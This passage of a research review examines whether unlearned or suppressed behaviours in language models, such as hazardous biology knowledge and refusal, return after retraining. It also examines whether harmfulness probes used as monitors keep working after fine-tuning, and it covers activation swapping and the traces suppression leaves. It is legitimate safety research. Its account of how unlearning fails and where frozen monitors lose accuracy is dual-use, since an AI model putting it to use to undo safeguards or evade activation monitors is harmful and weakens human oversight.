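A "return" can refer to the weights or the behaviour. If the weights did not return, the model may still have recovered the behaviour some other way. In experiments by Glass and colleagues, refusal recovered while the edit stayed in place. Related parts of the network may also have taken over, as Lo and colleagues propose.

If the behaviour did not return, the relearning may have been too weak. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) retrains unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,020 biology questions and tests them on 255 others. Some unlearning methods delayed relearning, but only at small learning rates, and none prevented it when the range of rates was wide enough. Runs at rates below 10⁻⁶ had not converged after 510 steps, so anyone who tried only those rates would have wrongly concluded that the forgetting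 was lasting.

The same suppressed model can also look resistant to relearning or not, depending on the data used to retrain it. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) splits hazardous questions into two halves, A and B, and retrains on one half before testing on the other. After a layered version of RMU, retraining on multiple-choice questions from B left accuracy on A at 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while retraining on A raised accuracy on B to 43%. When the relearning data were ordinary texts instead, accuracy was 41% on A and 53% on B.

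Relearning can be slow even when nothing is missing. Dividing an attention layer's query weights by 8 and multiplying its key weights by 8 leaves every output unchanged, because only their product matters, but it changes how fast the model learns. Suppose the query weight is 8 and the key weight is 1/8. Gradient descent changes their product at a rate proportional to the sum of their squares, which is about 64. Rescaling both weights to 1 keeps the product at 1 but reduces the sum to 2, so learning starts out at about 1/32 of the speed.

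*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) applies this kind of rescaling to models trained with and without harmful data. After 293 updates on the harmful task, the model trained without harmful data reached 58.5% accuracy on the training examples. Rescaling it by a factor of 8 raised this to 69.3%, about the same as the 68.9% reached by the model trained with harmful data. Rescaling could also slow the latter model's learning, lowering its accuracy to 61.5%. On held-out examples, this slowed model scored 42.7%, while the model trained without harmful data and rescaled by 8 scored 54.0%. These figures come from one training budget, but they show that learning speed does not directly measure the information a model contains.

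### "The outputs match, so the models are interchangeable"

The rescaled models are an extreme counterexample, because they give the same output for every input but respond differently to training. The two student models from Lee, Foote and colleagues are a less artificial counterexample. They matched the same teacher but relearned Korean at different speeds.

Models with matching scores can also have different representations. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) compares unlearned image classifiers with the original and with a model retrained without the forgotten data. Several unlearned models had output scores close to the retrained model's, but most of them had representations more similar to the original's, as measured by CKA.

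Whether such differences matter depends on how the model will be used. Matching outputs may be enough if a revived model only has to answer the kinds of questions researchers tested it on, but they are not enough for someone who plans to train the model further, edit it or monitor its activations.

### Four controls

Each control in the table tests a different alternative explanation, and existing studies include them unevenly.

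| Control | What it tests | Studies that include it |
|---|---|---|
| A model never taught the material, given the relearning data | Whether relearning taught the ability anew | Jain and colleagues; Siddiqui and colleagues; Lee, Foote and colleagues; *UNO* |
| The original model, given the same extra training | Whether that training would change any model in this way | Glass and colleagues; Sondej and colleagues; Chhabra and colleagues, for one of two tasks |
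| Several seeds or repeated runs | Whether the difference is larger than chance | Xu and colleagues, in some runs; Lo and colleagues |
| Relearning data without the test items | Whether the model memorized the answers while relearning | Xiao and colleagues; Siddiqui and colleagues; *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*; *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* |

No study seems to combine all four and also compare the revived model's internals with the original's. The biggest gap is in measuring the representations of a never-taught model after teaching it.

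Leaving the test items out of the relearning data is not a complete safeguard. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* finds that relearning data can bring back forgotten answers by sharing their sentence structure, and Phi-1.5 improved on TOFU without seeing the tested questions. Practice with the test format could also raise scores. To check for this effect, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trains filtered and unfiltered models on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing those about hazardous biology. The filtered model still did significantly worse on the biology test, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain its low score.

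### Whether probes carry over

If representations return, a probe trained on the original model may work unchanged on the relearned one, and safety findings such as a known refusal direction may still hold. If representations don't return, researchers have to repeat that work. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, from November 2026, is the largest test of such transfer so far, although its models are fine-tuned, not relearned.

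The study trained probes on eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, and tested the probes on 288 more of each. It then froze the probes and applied them to 138 versions of those models fine-tuned on ordinary data. Fine-tuning had weakened refusal in 84 of these versions, raising compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points.

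The main measure is retention, which is a probe's separation after fine-tuning divided by its separation before, so 1 means no loss. Separation is the gap between the probe's average scores on harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores. The table gives median retention at the last token of the request and at the last token before the answer.

| Token and probe | Refusal weakened | Refusal kept |
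|---|---|---|
| Request, frozen probe | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Request, frozen probe, requests from new sources | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Before the answer, frozen probe | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Before the answer, probe retrained on each model | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Before the answer, frozen probe for request length | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Applied at the request, the frozen probe worked as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Where refusal weakened, the activations had typically moved by about half the distance between the averages for harmful and harmless requests, but the two groups remained separated along the probe's direction. A probe can therefore still work even if the representations as a whole have not returned.

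Just before the answer, the gap between the averages fell to 53% of its original size and the spread of the scores grew by 30%. Together, these changes account for most of the drop to 0.38. The original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests there, compared with at most 3% at the request. But the probe still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly, so a new threshold would correct much of this error. Retraining the probe recovered about half of the lost separation, the part that had moved to other directions. No linear probe could recover the rest.

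The probe for request length serves as a control because length has nothing to do with harm. It also lost accuracy at the token before the answer, so fine-tuning disturbs the representation there in general. The harmfulness probe tracked refusal much more closely. Across all 138 models, the rank correlation between its retention and the rise in compliance was −0.87.

These results suggest checking a revived model one probe and one token position at a time. If both the frozen and the retrained probe work, the old monitor can be kept. If only the retrained probe works, the information is still present but the monitor needs replacing. Xiao and colleagues' findings suggest that probes reading the dominant components of the activations are more likely to keep working than probes reading minor ones, though nobody seems to have tested this. A working probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information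 the probe reads.

### Swapping activations between checkpoints

Activation swapping directly tests whether one checkpoint can use another's representations. It extends the cross-model patching that Chhabra and colleagues applied to single attention heads. Researchers replace all of a layer's activations in one checkpoint, the receiver, with those from another, the donor. Doing this at every token creates a hybrid with the donor's layers through that layer and the receiver's layers after it. If the hybrid works, the receiver's later layers can process the donor's representations.

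*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) used swaps between original and unlearned models, and restored some of the original weights, to find which parts suppress the answers. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) found that fine-tuned models can generally still process the activations of the models they came from. They also point out that recovered knowledge may come from the model that supplied the activations.

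If a relearned model gives the right answer from the original model's activations, its later layers are compatible with the original, but the answer is not evidence of what the relearned model knows. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU and another on everything except the forget set. The second model predicted 61% of the forget set's answer tokens correctly on its own. When they replaced its activation at the current token with the first model's, it predicted all of them. It had never learned those facts, so it must have read them from the first model's activation.

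Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, reverse the direction to measure how much knowledge remains in the unlearned model. They insert that model's activations into the original model, record how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls, and divide this fall by the fall caused by activations from a model never trained on the forget set. If the unlearned model's activations lower the log-probability by 0.5 and the never-trained model's lower it by 2, the ratio is 0.25, so unlearning erased about a quarter of the forget-set knowledge in that layer. The final score averages this ratio over layers, giving more weight to layers that hold more of the knowledge. As a check, models trained on half of the forget set scored between 0.46 and 0.50.

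This study also comes closest to applying the test to revived models. Lee, Kim and Jo retrained unlearned models on the forget set for one epoch and gave the never-trained model the same training. They wanted to check the reliability of their measure, so they asked whether its value changed equally in both cases. If the changes are a and b, the agreement is

1 − |a − b| / (|a| + |b|).

The average agreement was 0.90, which corresponds to one change being about 22% larger than the other. By this measure, the unlearned models regained the knowledge much as a model learning it for the first time would. But the test included only models that the measure already classed as unlearned, so it provides little evidence about models with shallow suppression. The average also doesn't show how closely any revived model matched the original. A measure based on CKA had an agreement of only 0.013, so its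 two changes usually had opposite signs or very different sizes. This is another reason to be cautious about CKA values after relearning.

A fuller test would swap activations between the revived and original models in both directions, at every layer. It would then repeat the swaps with a newly taught model and with the original after the same extra training. If the original model could use the revived model's activations better than the newly taught model's, that would be good evidence that the revived model had returned to the old representations.

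### Traces left after revival

Suppression can leave traces even after the original behaviour has returned. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models in three stages. In one experiment, they first trained models to answer harmful requests safely, which suppressed harmful answers. They then trained the models on unsafe answers until the rate of safe answers was back near its starting point, and finally repeated the safety training. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the third one worked. They found the same pattern for positive and negative film reviews and for broadly misaligned behaviour, over three seeds.

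In these experiments, a revived model was easier to suppress again. The third stage used the same kind of data as the first, so it's unclear whether suppressing the model with a different method would also be easier.

Huang's team also measured the probability that the revived models assigned to text from the first stage. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 in the original model, −1.152 after 128 steps of suppression followed by revival, and −1.041 after 1,024 steps followed by revival. The model revived after 1,024 steps thus gave each token about 40% more probability on average than the original did, although the two had similar safety scores.

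Their explanation is that the score counts only how often a model answers safely, not which safe answers it prefers. Suppose the original model spreads its refusals evenly over ten opening words, and safety training makes 60% of them start with one of those words. Later training can restore the old refusal rate without restoring the even spread. In the simplest version of their theory, new safety data that uses this opening then has six times as strong a pull, because the opening's share has risen from 10% to 60%. An opposing force, which grows as the refusals become less varied, cancels part of this increase.

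The comparison with the original model is not quite fair, because that model never received the second stage of training. That stage also contains answers to harmful requests, so it might by itself make the first stage's text more probable. Two thirds of the rise in log-probability was already present after 128 steps of suppression, and some of that may come from this effect. The further rise with longer suppression is better evidence of a trace. For the misaligned behaviour, the log-probabilities were noisier and did not rise steadily.

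The theory covers behaviours learned through fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues exclude RMU and knowledge acquired in pretraining. It is still an open question whether unlearned facts are also easier to remove a second time.

Traces may also be visible in activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that comparing a model's activations before and after narrow fine-tuning can reveal what the training was about. Comparing a revived model with its original in the same way could reveal the suppression, but relearning would leave its own traces. Training the original model on only the relearning data would show which traces come from relearning.
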